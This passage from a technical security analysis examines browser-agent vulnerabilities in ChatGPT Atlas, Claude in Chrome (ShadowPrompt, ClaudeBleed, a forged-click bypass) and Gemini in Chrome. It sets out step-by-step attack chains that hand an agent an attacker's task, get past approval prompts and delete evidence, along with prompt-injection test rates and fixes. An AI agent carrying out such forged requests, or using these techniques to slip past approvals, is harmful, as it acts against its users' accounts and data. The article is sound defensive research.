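The score has the same gap. OpenAI recorded a high loss of confidentiality within Atlas but no harm to any other system. Counting the GitHub theft, which the researchers demonstrated, would have raised the score, though one can argue for leaving it out because it required extra steps and depended on another company's sign-in process. OpenAI also recorded no loss of integrity, the measure for unauthorized changes, even though the exposed tools could add bookmarks and change preferences.

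A "critical" rating is harder to defend. The attack couldn't read pages or run programs, and the researchers who developed it stop short of calling it as bad as universal XSS. It also depended on two flaws in the forum. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11326 (GCVE-0-2026-11326)* (2026), another copy of the record, includes an assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack. A fair rating would probably be "high", between the two ratings.

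### What the fix left to chance

According to the CVE record, the flaw was fixed in Atlas version 1.2025.288.15, which limited access to the browser's privileged functions to `*.chatgpt.com`. The forum lost its access because it was on `openai.com`. If OpenAI had hosted it at `forum.chatgpt.com`, this change would not have stopped the attack.

The narrower list was still an improvement, because it removed a whole domain. But a developer who put a survey or help page on a new subdomain of `chatgpt.com` would also have given that page control of users' tabs, perhaps without realizing it.

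An attacker might not need a flaw in OpenAI's code. Companies often point a subdomain at an outside service and forget to remove the link when they stop using the service. Someone else can then register the abandoned name with that service and publish pages on the company's subdomain. The IETF standard describes this danger for OAuth wildcards and recommends exact addresses instead, but a browser that trusts a wildcard has the same problem. There is no public evidence that anyone found such a subdomain under `chatgpt.com`.

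OpenAI could have removed most of this risk by giving the browser controls only to the exact host that ran ChatGPT. It could also have limited the tools to returning each page's title and site name, which are usually enough for an assistant to find the right tab. With that second change, the forum script could still have rearranged tabs, but it would not have received the GitHub code. The change would have helped even against a script on ChatGPT's main page.

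The remaining wildcard did not matter much, because OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), OpenAI planned to split some of the agent's browsing features between its desktop app and a Chrome extension.

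## Claude in Chrome and the CAPTCHA subdomain

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's browser agent, a Chrome extension that users control from the side panel. In December 2025, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, reported that any website could give the extension a task, and that the user only had to visit the site for this to happen.

Koi Security called the attack ShadowPrompt and published it in March 2026. Like the Comet attack, it combined a wildcard pattern with a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw on a subdomain. This time the flaw was in an outdated version of a supplier's code.

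### The onboarding message

Anthropic prepared a demonstration for new users. A page could start it by sending the extension a message called `onboarding_task`, which included a prompt. The extension passed the prompt to Claude, which carried it out as if it were the user's request.

The message handler accepted this message with any prompt from any page on `*.claude.ai`. If the page had sent only the name of a demonstration and the extension had looked up the prompt in its own list, a forged message could only have started one of the demonstrations. Sending the whole prompt lets the company write new demonstrations without updating the extension, but it also let a forged message use this beginners' feature to give Claude any command.

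Unlike Comet's test commands, which were leftovers that no user needed, the onboarding message was part of the product, so Anthropic would not have found this problem by searching for forgotten test code. A reviewer would have had to ask what the message could do besides start a demonstration.

### A supplier's code on Anthropic's subdomain

To send the message, Yomtov needed to run JavaScript on `claude.ai` or one of its subdomains. Anthropic uses CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) from Arkose Labs, which hosts their code on `a-cdn.claude.ai`.

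Companies often give a supplier one of their subdomains, partly because browsers and ad blockers are more likely to restrict content from an unrelated domain. The address carries the company's name, but the supplier writes the code and decides when to change it. The same-origin policy kept the CAPTCHA code from reading conversations on `claude.ai`, but the wildcard let it send prompts to the extension just as Anthropic's own site could.

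Most of the Arkose components that Yomtov examined seemed sound. But one had a version number, 1.26.0, in its address. Yomtov tried lower numbers and found an older version still online, with a flaw the current version didn't have.

Suppliers have good reason to keep old versions online, since deleting one could break a customer's site that still loads it. But whoever links to a file chooses the version, so an attacker's page could load the old puzzle even if Anthropic's own pages always loaded the newest one. A security scan that covered only the files Anthropic's pages were using would have missed the old one. To remove a flaw like this, the supplier has to take down the old file as well as publish a new one.

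The old component received its settings from the surrounding page through `window.postMessage`, and it didn't check which site had sent them. The settings included the words to display in the puzzle, which the component inserted into its page as HTML. An attacker could send a script in place of the words, and it would run with the origin of `a-cdn.claude.ai`. (Security researchers call this DOM-based XSS, because the fault is in the page's own JavaScript and not on the server.)

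Arkose could have prevented this by checking the sender's origin or by displaying the words as plain text. React, the toolkit Arkose used to build the component, does the latter by default. The option that turns this protection off has "dangerously" in its name, so a reviewer could have found the fault with a text search.

### The hidden frame

The Comet attack began when the victim clicked a link to a Perplexity site. ShadowPrompt didn't need a click, because a website can load a CAPTCHA in a frame inside its own page. The attack went like this:

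1. The victim opened the attacker's page, which loaded the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame.
2. The page sent the component a script in place of the puzzle's words.
3. The script ran in the frame as part of `a-cdn.claude.ai` and sent the extension an onboarding message containing the attacker's prompt.
4. Chrome delivered the message because the frame's address matched the wildcard, and the extension gave the prompt to Claude.

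The address bar showed the attacker's site throughout, but this didn't affect Chrome's check. The extension was already signed in, so the attacker didn't have to sign the victim in anywhere, unlike the researchers on OpenAI's forum.

Anthropic could have blocked the hidden frame by refusing all messages from embedded frames. The CAPTCHA server could also have told browsers to let only Anthropic's sites embed the component. An attacker might have got around either measure by opening the component in a separate window, but a victim would have been more likely to notice.

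### What Koi demonstrated

In Koi's video, a malicious website uses the flaw to steal an access token for the victim's Google account, which gives the attacker lasting access to Gmail, Drive and Contacts. Koi reports that this agent takeover triggered no permission prompts.

According to Koi, an attacker could have done "practically anything", including sending emails as the victim and exporting their conversations with AI models. Koi demonstrated only the Google theft, but the rest is plausible because Claude can act wherever the user is signed in. Zenity Labs had raised a similar concern by early January 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026), Zenity warned that the extension stays logged in and so keeps access to services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity.

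Koi's claim that "the victim sees nothing" is less convincing. The victim couldn't see the hidden frame, but the attacker's prompt appeared in Claude's side panel as a request from the user, and in the video Claude worked in the active tab. A victim watching the screen might have noticed a task they hadn't typed. Koi adds that a malicious site could have used background tabs instead, but the video doesn't show this.

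The attacker could do only what the extension allowed and what Claude agreed to do, so Yomtov exaggerated in telling The Hacker News (2026) that the attacker "completely controls your browser". Koi reports that more than 3 million people had the extension, but not that anyone used the flaw against them.

Koi sells a service that monitors browser extensions for companies, and its article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, so it benefits if extensions seem dangerous. The main findings are still credible because Koi describes both faults in enough detail for Anthropic and Arkose to check them. Koi also says both companies confirmed the problem within about a day and then fixed it.

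### Two months of repairs

Koi gives these dates for the repairs:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2025 | Koi reports the attack to Anthropic |
| December 27 | Anthropic confirms the flaw |
| January 15, 2026 | Anthropic releases a fix for the extension |
| January 18 | Koi confirms that the attack no longer works |
| January 27 | Anthropic closes the report |
| January 29 | Anthropic reopens the report |
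| February 3 | Koi reports the XSS flaw to Arkose Labs |
| February 4 | Arkose Labs confirms the flaw |
| February 19 | Arkose Labs fixes the flaw and blocks the old address |
| February 24 | A full retest finds both problems fixed, and the report closes |

The January fix made the extension accept messages only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`. Koi advises users to make sure they have version 1.0.41 or later, which it says is safe from this attack.

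When Koi repeated the attack on the fixed extension, it got the error "Untrusted origin". This suggests that Anthropic put the new check in the message handler. If Anthropic had removed the CAPTCHA subdomain from the manifest, Chrome itself would have blocked the message and returned a different error. The manifest may therefore still have contained the wildcard. A check in the handler can work just as well, but developers have to remember to add it to each new handler, whereas a narrower manifest would protect all of them.

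Anthropic reopened the report to protect people who still had an older version of the extension. Chrome normally updates extensions automatically, but a computer can keep an old version, for instance if an employer controls its updates. The older versions still accepted messages from the CAPTCHA subdomain, and the flawed component was still online. Arkose could protect all these users at once by blocking the component on its server.

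They could have had this protection sooner. Koi's timeline shows no report to Arkose until 39 days after the report to Anthropic, and Arkose then fixed the flaw in 16 days. If Koi or Anthropic had told Arkose at the start, and Arkose had worked at the same speed, the component would have been gone before Anthropic released its fix.

Even the exact address doesn't identify who wrote the code running on `claude.ai`. By July 2026, researchers were warning that other extensions could manipulate Claude, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*.

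### Why this differs from prompt injection

In ordinary prompt injection, the model receives a genuine request from the user and a hidden instruction from the attacker. The user might ask for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails might contain an instruction for Claude to forward all the others. Developers can train the model to follow the request and distrust instructions in the emails.

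In ShadowPrompt, as in the Comet attack, the attacker's text was the request, so this training would not have helped.

Anthropic's later defenses have the same limitation. Anthropic describes them in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the extension's release on all paid plans. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) covered the announcement in late August. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing collection of attacks. It also uses detectors called probes to scan tool results, including the text of any page or email Claude opens, and warn Claude about likely attacks. A classifier then reviews each action before Claude takes it and blocks those that are unsafe or don't match the user's request. Because of this classifier, Claude no longer has to ask for approval at every step, although users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

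A prompt sent through the onboarding message would not have been in a tool result, so the probes would not have scanned it. The classifier would have compared Claude's actions with the attacker's request and found that they matched. It might still have blocked an obviously dangerous action, such as sending an access token to a stranger. It would have been less likely to block something users often ask for, such as sharing a document.

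Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, argues that an attack would have to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. This is reasonable for text on a web page, but both defenses depend on the request really coming from the user, so one forged request can weaken both.

### What the injection rates measure

Anthropic has published test results for prompt injection since it announced the pilot version of the extension in August 2025. It tried 123 attacks on Claude while Claude was acting without approval, and 23.6% succeeded. New safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic advised against letting the extension act without approval.

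In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Koi reported ShadowPrompt a month later.

The table shows these results with some from 2026. The last two rows come from a test of agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer through its screen. The other rows come from tests that Anthropic developed for browser agents.

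| Published | Model and safeguards | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot, no added safeguards | 123 test cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Pilot, added safeguards | 123 test cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | Automated attacker | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | Professional testers' attacks | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, probes and classifier | Professional testers' attacks | 0% |
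| August 2026 | Fable 5, probes and classifier | Professional testers' attacks | 0.3% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% |

Opus 4.5 went from 1.4% to 16.7% mainly because Anthropic had switched to a harder test. Its newest models had stopped every attack in the old one, so it retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional testers. (The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The later one leaves out attacks that Claude never encountered.)

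Results on the benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The September system card gives a rate of 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added 670 attacks to the set it reports.

Even so, Claude has become much harder to attack this way. Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models, and Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all of them without any safeguards designed for prompt injection. The best model from another company had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 did worst when it operated a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1%. For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios.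 Anthropic has released newer models since Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a further system card from November.

The 0.3% rate is an average over many different attacks, most of which fail, so it doesn't mean that an attacker would succeed with three users in every thousand. An attacker who finds an attack that works can send it to thousands of people, and it may work on most of them. Anthropic also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, since a model may resist those and still fall for new ones. Its latest browser test used attacks developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7.

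None of these tests would have detected ShadowPrompt, because they begin with a genuine request and hide the attack in something the agent reads. An extension could get a perfect score even with a dangerous wildcard in its manifest.

A more relevant measure is how often Claude refuses a harmful request from its user. Anthropic gave its models 112 malicious tasks to do on a computer, such as surveillance and unauthorized data collection. Opus 5 refused about 94% of them, and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, refused about 86%. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but Claude seems much more likely to carry out a harmful instruction if it appears to come from the user. An attacker can also make a request that looks ordinary, such as sending last month's invoices to an accountant, and Claude can't tell from the text that the user didn't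 write it.

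## Claude in Chrome commanded by other extensions

In January 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude extension to accept messages only from `https://claude.ai`. This blocked the CAPTCHA subdomain, but other extensions can run scripts on `claude.ai`. On April 27, the browser security company LayerX told Anthropic that an extension could use such a script to give Claude any task. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed.

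The attack used the same message as ShadowPrompt, `onboarding_task`. Anthropic's January fix had changed who could send this message but not what it could contain, so the handler still passed any prompt to Claude. In May, Anthropic added an approval step and then replaced free text with a fixed list of tasks. Both changes reduced the danger, but other extensions could still start tasks.

### Why an exact address was not enough

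LayerX built a small test extension with one content script, which ran on `claude.ai` in the main world. The attack went like this:

1. The user opened `claude.ai`, and Chrome ran the test extension's script alongside the page's own JavaScript.
2. The script called the messaging function that Chrome offers to the page and addressed a message to the Claude extension.
3. Chrome looked up the address of the frame that had sent the message. It was on `https://claude.ai`, which the manifest allowed.
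4. Chrome delivered the message and named `https://claude.ai` as the sender's origin.
5. The message handler compared this origin with the one it accepted, found a match, and passed the prompt to Claude.

Chrome correctly reported to the handler that the message came from a page on `claude.ai`. But two programs were running in that page, and Chrome doesn't report which of them called the messaging function.

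Anthropic couldn't have solved this with a stricter check of the same kind. Refusing messages from embedded frames wouldn't have stopped LayerX's script, because it ran in the main page. Checking the message format wouldn't have stopped it either, because the script could copy a genuine message.

LayerX blames the flaw on trusting the origin instead of the "execution context", meaning the program that is running. The diagnosis is fair, but it makes the repair sound easier than it is, because Chrome gave Anthropic nothing besides the origin to check.

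### Whether the attacker needs no permissions

According to LayerX, an extension with "no special permissions at all" could take over Claude. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* and CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* repeated this. The claim is correct in a narrow sense, because a content script declared in the manifest needs no API or host permissions, even if it runs in the main world.

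But the developer has to list the sites where the script will run, and Chrome includes those sites in the warning people see when they install the extension. For a script on `claude.ai`, the warning is "Read and change your data on claude.ai", the same as for a host permission. So the user does grant the extension access to the site. An extension without that access couldn't have sent the message, so it's also too broad to say that any extension could do this. The Hacker News later described the attacker more accurately as an extension that can run a script on `claude.ai`.

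But the warning offers little protection. It suggests that the extension can see the user's conversations with Claude, and gives the user no reason to think it could also reach their email. People who use Claude a lot may well install small tools for the site. One example from Firefox is Oni, in *Yes, Claude*, an add-on that shows the user's Claude usage in the toolbar and requires access to their data on `claude.ai`. Nothing about it is suspicious, and Anthropic's extension doesn't run in Firefox. But a malicious Chrome extension could offer the same feature, ask for the same access, and have everything it needed for ClaudeBleed.

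Many popular extensions, such as ad blockers, have access to every site. An attacker who bought one or broke into its developer's account could add a script for `claude.ai` in an update, and Chrome wouldn't show a new warning because the user had already accepted a broader one. But such an extension can already read Gmail directly, so ClaudeBleed added the most access for extensions that were limited to `claude.ai`.

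LayerX overstates the problem when it concludes from this that the flaw "effectively breaks Chrome's extension security model". Chrome let an extension with access to a page act as that page, as its documentation describes, but Anthropic had connected the page to something much more powerful.

### What LayerX made Claude do

The researchers used their test extension to make Claude:

- open a Google Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with an outsider
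- send an email from the user's account
- take source code from a private GitHub repository
- summarize the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address, and delete the sent message

LayerX's script couldn't see Claude's replies because they appeared in the side panel of Anthropic's extension. The researchers therefore judged their success by the effects, such as a private file becoming shared. A real attacker couldn't see the replies either, so to steal data, they would have to tell Claude to send it somewhere.

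Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions and refused some requests, but LayerX reports that it got past both kinds of protection.

In the last demonstration, deleting the sent email removed the most obvious trace of the attack, and the remaining activity looked like a user working with an assistant. CyberScoop points out that security teams often have nothing clearly malicious to detect in such a case.

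A later Anthropic help page, *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, lists deleting emails among the actions that Claude may not take in any approval mode. Users shouldn't rely on that list as if the software enforced it. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes such limits as "guardrails the model follows rather than limits it cannot cross". Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, but the distinction is sound, because a model that has learned not to delete emails may still delete them, whereas an extension without access to Gmail can't.

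### The approval step in version 1.0.70

Anthropic told LayerX on April 28 that someone had already reported the same problem and that an upcoming version would remove the message handler. But LayerX found the handler still there in version 1.0.70, released on May 6. Anthropic had instead added an approval step, a request shown to the user in the side panel before Claude opened a site, clicked on a page or summarized its contents.

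The side panel was a good place for the approval button because other extensions can't run content scripts there, so they can't press it. They could if the button were in a web page like Comet's sidecar.

However, the approval step applied only in the default mode, which Anthropic then called "Ask before acting". If a user chose "Act without asking", an attacker's task ran as it had before. LayerX reports that it could also bypass the approval step in the default mode. According to Borah, researchers did this within a day of the release.

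Anthropic didn't explain why it kept the handler and didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. The plan may have changed because removing the handler would have disabled the onboarding demonstrations, or at least forced Anthropic to start them another way.

Chrome can't identify the script that sent the message, so Anthropic was right to ask the user, although LayerX criticizes the update for adding a layer to the interface instead of checking the sender. But Anthropic shouldn't have let a task from a website run in a mode where Claude doesn't ask. A user who chooses "Act without asking" trusts Claude to carry out their own requests, but not necessarily those from a web page.

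### Nine fixed tasks and a forged click

Later in May, Anthropic also limited what a website could ask for. It stored nine prompts inside the extension, and a page could now only choose one of them. This is how the changes affected outside senders:

| Version of the extension | Who could start a task | What the task could be |
|---|---|---|
| Before the January repair | Any page on `claude.ai` or its subdomains | Anything |
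| From the January repair to 1.0.69 | Any script on `claude.ai` | Anything |
| 1.0.70 | Any script on `claude.ai` | Anything, with approval in the default mode |
| 1.0.72 to 1.0.80 | Any script on `claude.ai` | One of nine tasks, with approval in the default mode |

The list is "a real improvement", as The Hacker News says. A reviewer can read the nine prompts and work out the worst each could do, which is impossible when a page can send any sentence. An attacker could no longer tell Claude to share a file or email a summary to a stranger.

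Ax Sharma, a researcher at Manifold Security, found that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks by faking a click. Manifold reported this to Anthropic on May 21 and published it in July.

The tasks started from a button on `claude.ai`. A content script from Anthropic's extension waited for a click on that button and read the task's name from it. If the name was on the list, the script made the extension open the side panel with the matching prompt. The script didn't check whether a person had clicked.

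A handler can easily check whether a user made a click, because browsers mark each event on a page with a property called `isTrusted`. It is true if the user caused the event and false if a script created it, and a script on the page can't change it. Browsers allow scripted clicks because they have ordinary uses, such as automated testing, and leave each handler to decide which clicks to accept. Anthropic's handler accepted all of them. Manifold demonstrated this by running six lines of JavaScript in the developer console on `claude.ai`. The log recorded `isTrusted` as false, but the extension treated the click as real.

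In ClaudeBleed, the attacker's script sent a message to Anthropic's extension. With the forged click, the script only changed the page, and Anthropic's own content script sent the message. Chrome never checked `externally_connectable`, so the forged click would have worked even if Anthropic had removed `claude.ai` from that setting. The attacker's script didn't have to run in the main world, because scripts in the isolated world can also add buttons to a page and click them.

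Three of the nine tasks were practice exercises for new users. Three more used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and the last three read the user's Gmail, their calendar, and their latest Google Doc with its comments. Some tasks also made changes. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, one searched the inbox for promotional emails and clicked their unsubscribe links, and another modified sales leads in Salesforce.

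Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out the list's weakness, which is that it changed what someone could ask for but not who could ask. Anthropic could have made the list much safer by including only exercises on a demonstration page with invented data, but most of the tasks used the user's real accounts.

A fixed prompt can also lead Claude to text that an attacker wrote. An attacker could email a prompt injection to a Gmail user, then use a forged click to make Claude open the inbox. Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection would at least apply here.

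### How serious the forged click was

Manifold rated the flaw's severity on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. It scored the flaw 7.7 (high) in the default mode and 9.6 (critical) with "Act without asking" turned on, because in that mode the task ran without any request for approval.

In the default mode, the forged click loaded the prompt into the side panel, and the user had to approve it before Claude read anything. A user who hadn't asked for a task might well refuse, but they might also approve it because the prompt was a genuine Anthropic example and appeared while they were on Anthropic's site. A score of 7.7 seems somewhat high for an attack that requires this mistake, but the flaw is still worth fixing because it can put an unrequested task in front of the user.

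The 9.6 score is harder to justify. An attacker couldn't write the task, and the results appeared in the side panel, where the attacker's script couldn't read them. The demonstration that The Hacker News describes showed a task starting but did not show private data reaching an attacker. The likely harm was unwanted changes, such as altered sales records, unless the attacker also succeeded with a prompt injection. That score would suit ClaudeBleed better, since LayerX showed files and source code leaving the victim's accounts.

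The 9.6 came from the company that found the flaw, while the 6.0 for the Atlas flaw came from OpenAI, Atlas's maker, so the numbers are not much use for comparing the two products.

Some coverage also made the forged click sound worse than it was. Malwarebytes treated it as part of ClaudeBleed and warned that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails or copy private GitHub repositories. LayerX had demonstrated both, but that was before Anthropic introduced the list of nine tasks.

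Manifold classed the forged click as a form of prompt injection, and LayerX used the same term for ClaudeBleed. The term can mislead people about the fix, because training the model to distrust web pages wouldn't have stopped either attack, just as it wouldn't have stopped ShadowPrompt. Manifold got the same result with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, as one would expect if the fault was in the extension.

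The technical finding is solid. Manifold tested version 1.0.80, released on July 7, and found the relevant code byte-for-byte identical to that in 1.0.72. The Hacker News then independently downloaded 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store and inspected all 90 of its JavaScript files. The click handler still had no `isTrusted` check, eight releases after the version in Manifold's report.

### A permission setting in the panel's address

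Manifold reported a second flaw at the same time. The side panel is a page inside the extension with its own address, and the extension can put settings in that address when it opens the panel. One setting, `skipPermissions`, made Claude start work without asking for approval. A red banner warned the user that Claude could take most actions online, but it appeared only after the session had begun.

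The setting was meant for tasks that users schedule to run regularly, because a task that runs at six in the morning can't wait for someone to approve each step. According to TechRadar, only this scheduling feature was supposed to open the panel with approvals turned off. But the panel didn't check what had opened it, so it turned approvals off whenever the setting was in the address.

Manifold acknowledged that an attacker couldn't use this directly, because only the extension could build such an address. But a later mistake elsewhere in the extension might let an outsider choose part of the address. A forged click could then start a task that read the user's email without asking, even if the user had chosen to approve every action.

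Manifold recommended that the panel always start in the mode that asks for approval and ignore any permission setting in its address. Scheduled tasks would then need another way to run unattended. For example, when the user creates a scheduled task, the extension could record in its own storage that the task may run unattended. The panel would look up the task there and skip approvals only for that task's prompt.

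### Why Anthropic closed both reports

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports on May 22 and later closed both without a fix. It closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked the `skipPermissions` report as informative, a label for findings that a company doesn't consider vulnerabilities. It reasoned that only the extension sets `skipPermissions`, and only for tasks that the user has already told it to run unattended.

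Grouping the forged click with ClaudeBleed makes some sense because both depend on another extension's script being on `claude.ai`. But they reached Claude by different routes, so a developer could fix one without fixing the other, and Anthropic may have done that. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before June 9, although the click handler hadn't changed. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic still planned a fix or had accepted the remaining risk.

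Anthropic might reasonably have accepted it for users in the default mode, who still had to approve the task. It's harder to see why Anthropic would leave out the `isTrusted` check, which Manifold says takes one line of code.

The decision about `skipPermissions` is easier to defend, because nobody had shown that an outsider could use the setting. Still, LayerX had reported in May that it could get around the approval step in version 1.0.70. That recent report gave Anthropic good reason to remove an unnecessary way to turn off approvals.

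As of July 14, neither finding had a CVE entry, and Anthropic had published no advisory. This matters to companies because they often rely on CVE entries to decide which software needs attention.

### The extension in December 2026

It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has fixed the forged-click flaw. Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* lists version 1.0.105, which Anthropic released on November 4. Anthropic has had many chances to change the code since version 1.0.80, but neither it nor an outside researcher appears to have announced a fix or published a new test.

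Borah wrote in September that ClaudeBleed was closed, but gave no source and said in the same article that researchers had bypassed the only fix it mentions. Later that month, The Hacker News reported that Forever Security had used another extension to control Claude in a test of five products. That test seems to contradict Borah, though it may have involved an older version of Claude's extension. In November, Weizman argued more generally in *ThisBash Escape* that a signed-in web session doesn't prove that the user authorized a command.

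Many more people would now be exposed. The extension's Chrome Web Store page, Anthropic's *Claude*, showed 9 million users in June, and Extension Auditor counted 21 million by November.

The approval modes have also changed since Manifold calculated its scores. By August, according to Anthropic, there were three:

- "Manually approve" replaced "Ask before acting". Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use, and the user approves it.
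- "Automatically approve" is new. Claude checks each action for safety and stops to ask only when necessary.
- "Skip all approvals" replaced "Act without asking". Claude doesn't ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Automatic approval became the default with the general release on August 26. If the click handler hasn't changed, a forged click might start the Gmail task without the approval prompt that protected most users in July. Anthropic's classifier would probably allow the task, because reading the inbox would match the request, which is one of the company's own examples. Anthropic mentions neither ClaudeBleed nor the forged click in its release announcement.

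Users can protect themselves without waiting for an answer. Chrome lets people create separate profiles, each with its own extensions and sign-ins, so they can keep Claude in a profile with no other extensions to attack it. Borah suggests keeping email, source code and the controls of cloud services out of any profile an agent uses, which would also limit the damage from prompt injection. This is less practical for people who installed Claude to deal with their email, but they can choose "Manually approve" and remove extensions that have access to `claude.ai`. Companies on Anthropic's business plans can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites.

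### Signed messages and extension IDs

LayerX recommends that the page prove its identity to the extension, for example by signing its requests. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can tell that the sender had access to the key. Signatures would have stopped ShadowPrompt, because a script on the CAPTCHA subdomain couldn't have used the main site's key.

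They wouldn't stop another extension that runs scripts in the main world of `claude.ai` itself, because the page's code has to be able to use the key and those scripts can do whatever that code can do. Browsers can store a key so that scripts can use it but not copy it. That wouldn't prevent this attack, since the attacker's script could still have the browser sign its message.

Anthropic could also keep the key on its server and have the page request a signature for each task. But another extension's script could make the same request from the same page, and the browser would attach the user's sign-in cookie as usual. Single-use tokens prevent an attacker from reusing an old message, but the script can request a new token. The underlying problem, which Rob Wu had pointed out in the discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, is that the other extension can read anything the page can.

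The server could refuse to sign until the user had confirmed the task somewhere outside the page, such as in a phone app. That would work, but the protection would come from the confirmation, so Anthropic could get the same benefit more simply by asking for confirmation in the side panel.

LayerX also suggests that `externally_connectable` should list trusted extension IDs instead of web addresses. Chrome can reliably identify another extension, and it wouldn't accept a message from a script in the page as coming from a trusted extension. But Anthropic's website has no extension ID, so this change would close the channel to the website as well as the attacker. That would have stopped ClaudeBleed, but not the forged click, which didn't use the channel.

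Anthropic could close both routes by moving the onboarding buttons to a page inside the extension, where other extensions' content scripts can't run. A new user could still start a demonstration with one click, and `claude.ai` wouldn't need the ability to start tasks. Anthropic would have to update the extension to change that page, but it already has to do that to change the nine prompts.

### Real clicks and single-action approvals

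Checking `isTrusted` would stop the forged click as Manifold demonstrated it. Anthropic should add the check, since it would take almost no work and ordinary users wouldn't notice it.

However, a real click doesn't prove that the user knew what they were starting. Another extension could change the page so that a button for a harmless exercise specified the Gmail task instead. It could also make the real button invisible and place it over something the user was about to click, a technique called clickjacking. In both cases `isTrusted` would be true. To prevent this, Claude in Chrome has to show the task in its own panel and wait for the user to confirm it there.

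LayerX's remaining recommendation is to tie each approval to a specific action and let it be used only once. If Claude wanted to share a document, for example, the Claude extension would record the document and recipient, show both to the user, and create an approval valid only for that combination. If either changed, or if Claude wanted to share a second document, the extension would have to ask again. This is the most useful of LayerX's proposals because it works even when the extension is wrong about who sent the request.

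Claude's manual mode offers something like this on certain sites, where the user can allow a single action. Usually, though, the user approves a whole plan, and Claude works through it without asking about most steps. Anthropic says that Claude won't depart from an approved plan without permission. Borah reports a test in which Claude went to a site that wasn't in the plan, but doesn't say who ran the test. The extension's code could enforce the plan's list of sites by refusing to open any others, so the limit wouldn't depend on the model.

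Tying approvals to actions is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. When a program shares a file, it calls a sharing function and specifies the recipient. Claude often shares a file by clicking buttons on a web page, and the extension may be able to show the user only where Claude is about to click, which says very little about what the user is approving. The extension could describe the result more precisely if Claude used Google's programming interface for Drive, but much of the appeal of a browser agent is that it works on sites without such an interface.

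Borah warns that people who see too many approval requests will switch to a mode that doesn't ask, which removes the protection. Anthropic could reserve single-action approvals for steps that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or sharing a file, and for every task that starts from a website. Approvals for tasks started from a website would hardly bother anyone, because most people go through the onboarding demonstrations only once.

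## Gemini in Chrome and four other assistants

Anthropic's assistant is a Chrome extension, so Anthropic has to rely on the information Chrome provides about the sender of a message. Google makes both Chrome and the Gemini assistant inside it, so it could have kept extensions away from the assistant altogether. But Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with common permissions could run its own code in Gemini's panel and use the panel's access to the camera, the microphone and the user's files.

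Unit 42 reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-0628, on October 23, 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026.

### One address with two levels of power

Anyone can open the Gemini chatbot in a tab at `gemini.google.com`. Chrome users can also open it in a panel called Gemini Live in Chrome, from a button at the top of the browser window. According to Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026), the panel runs the Gemini web app with special privileges.

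The Gemini app has the same address, `gemini.google.com/app`, in a tab and in the panel, but it can do more in the panel. In a tab, it has no more power than any other website, and Chrome asks the user before letting it use the camera. In the panel, Chrome connects it to functions that read local files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone. The assistant needs functions like these to see what the user sees and carry out complex tasks.

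This design was safer than OpenAI's in Atlas, where any page on either of two domains could use the browser's controls from an ordinary tab. An attacker who ran a script on the Gemini site in a tab would not have gained any of the panel's powers. But Google still let a web page control part of the browser, which is hard to reconcile with the Chromium project's rule against acting on messages from websites.

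### How an extension changed the panel

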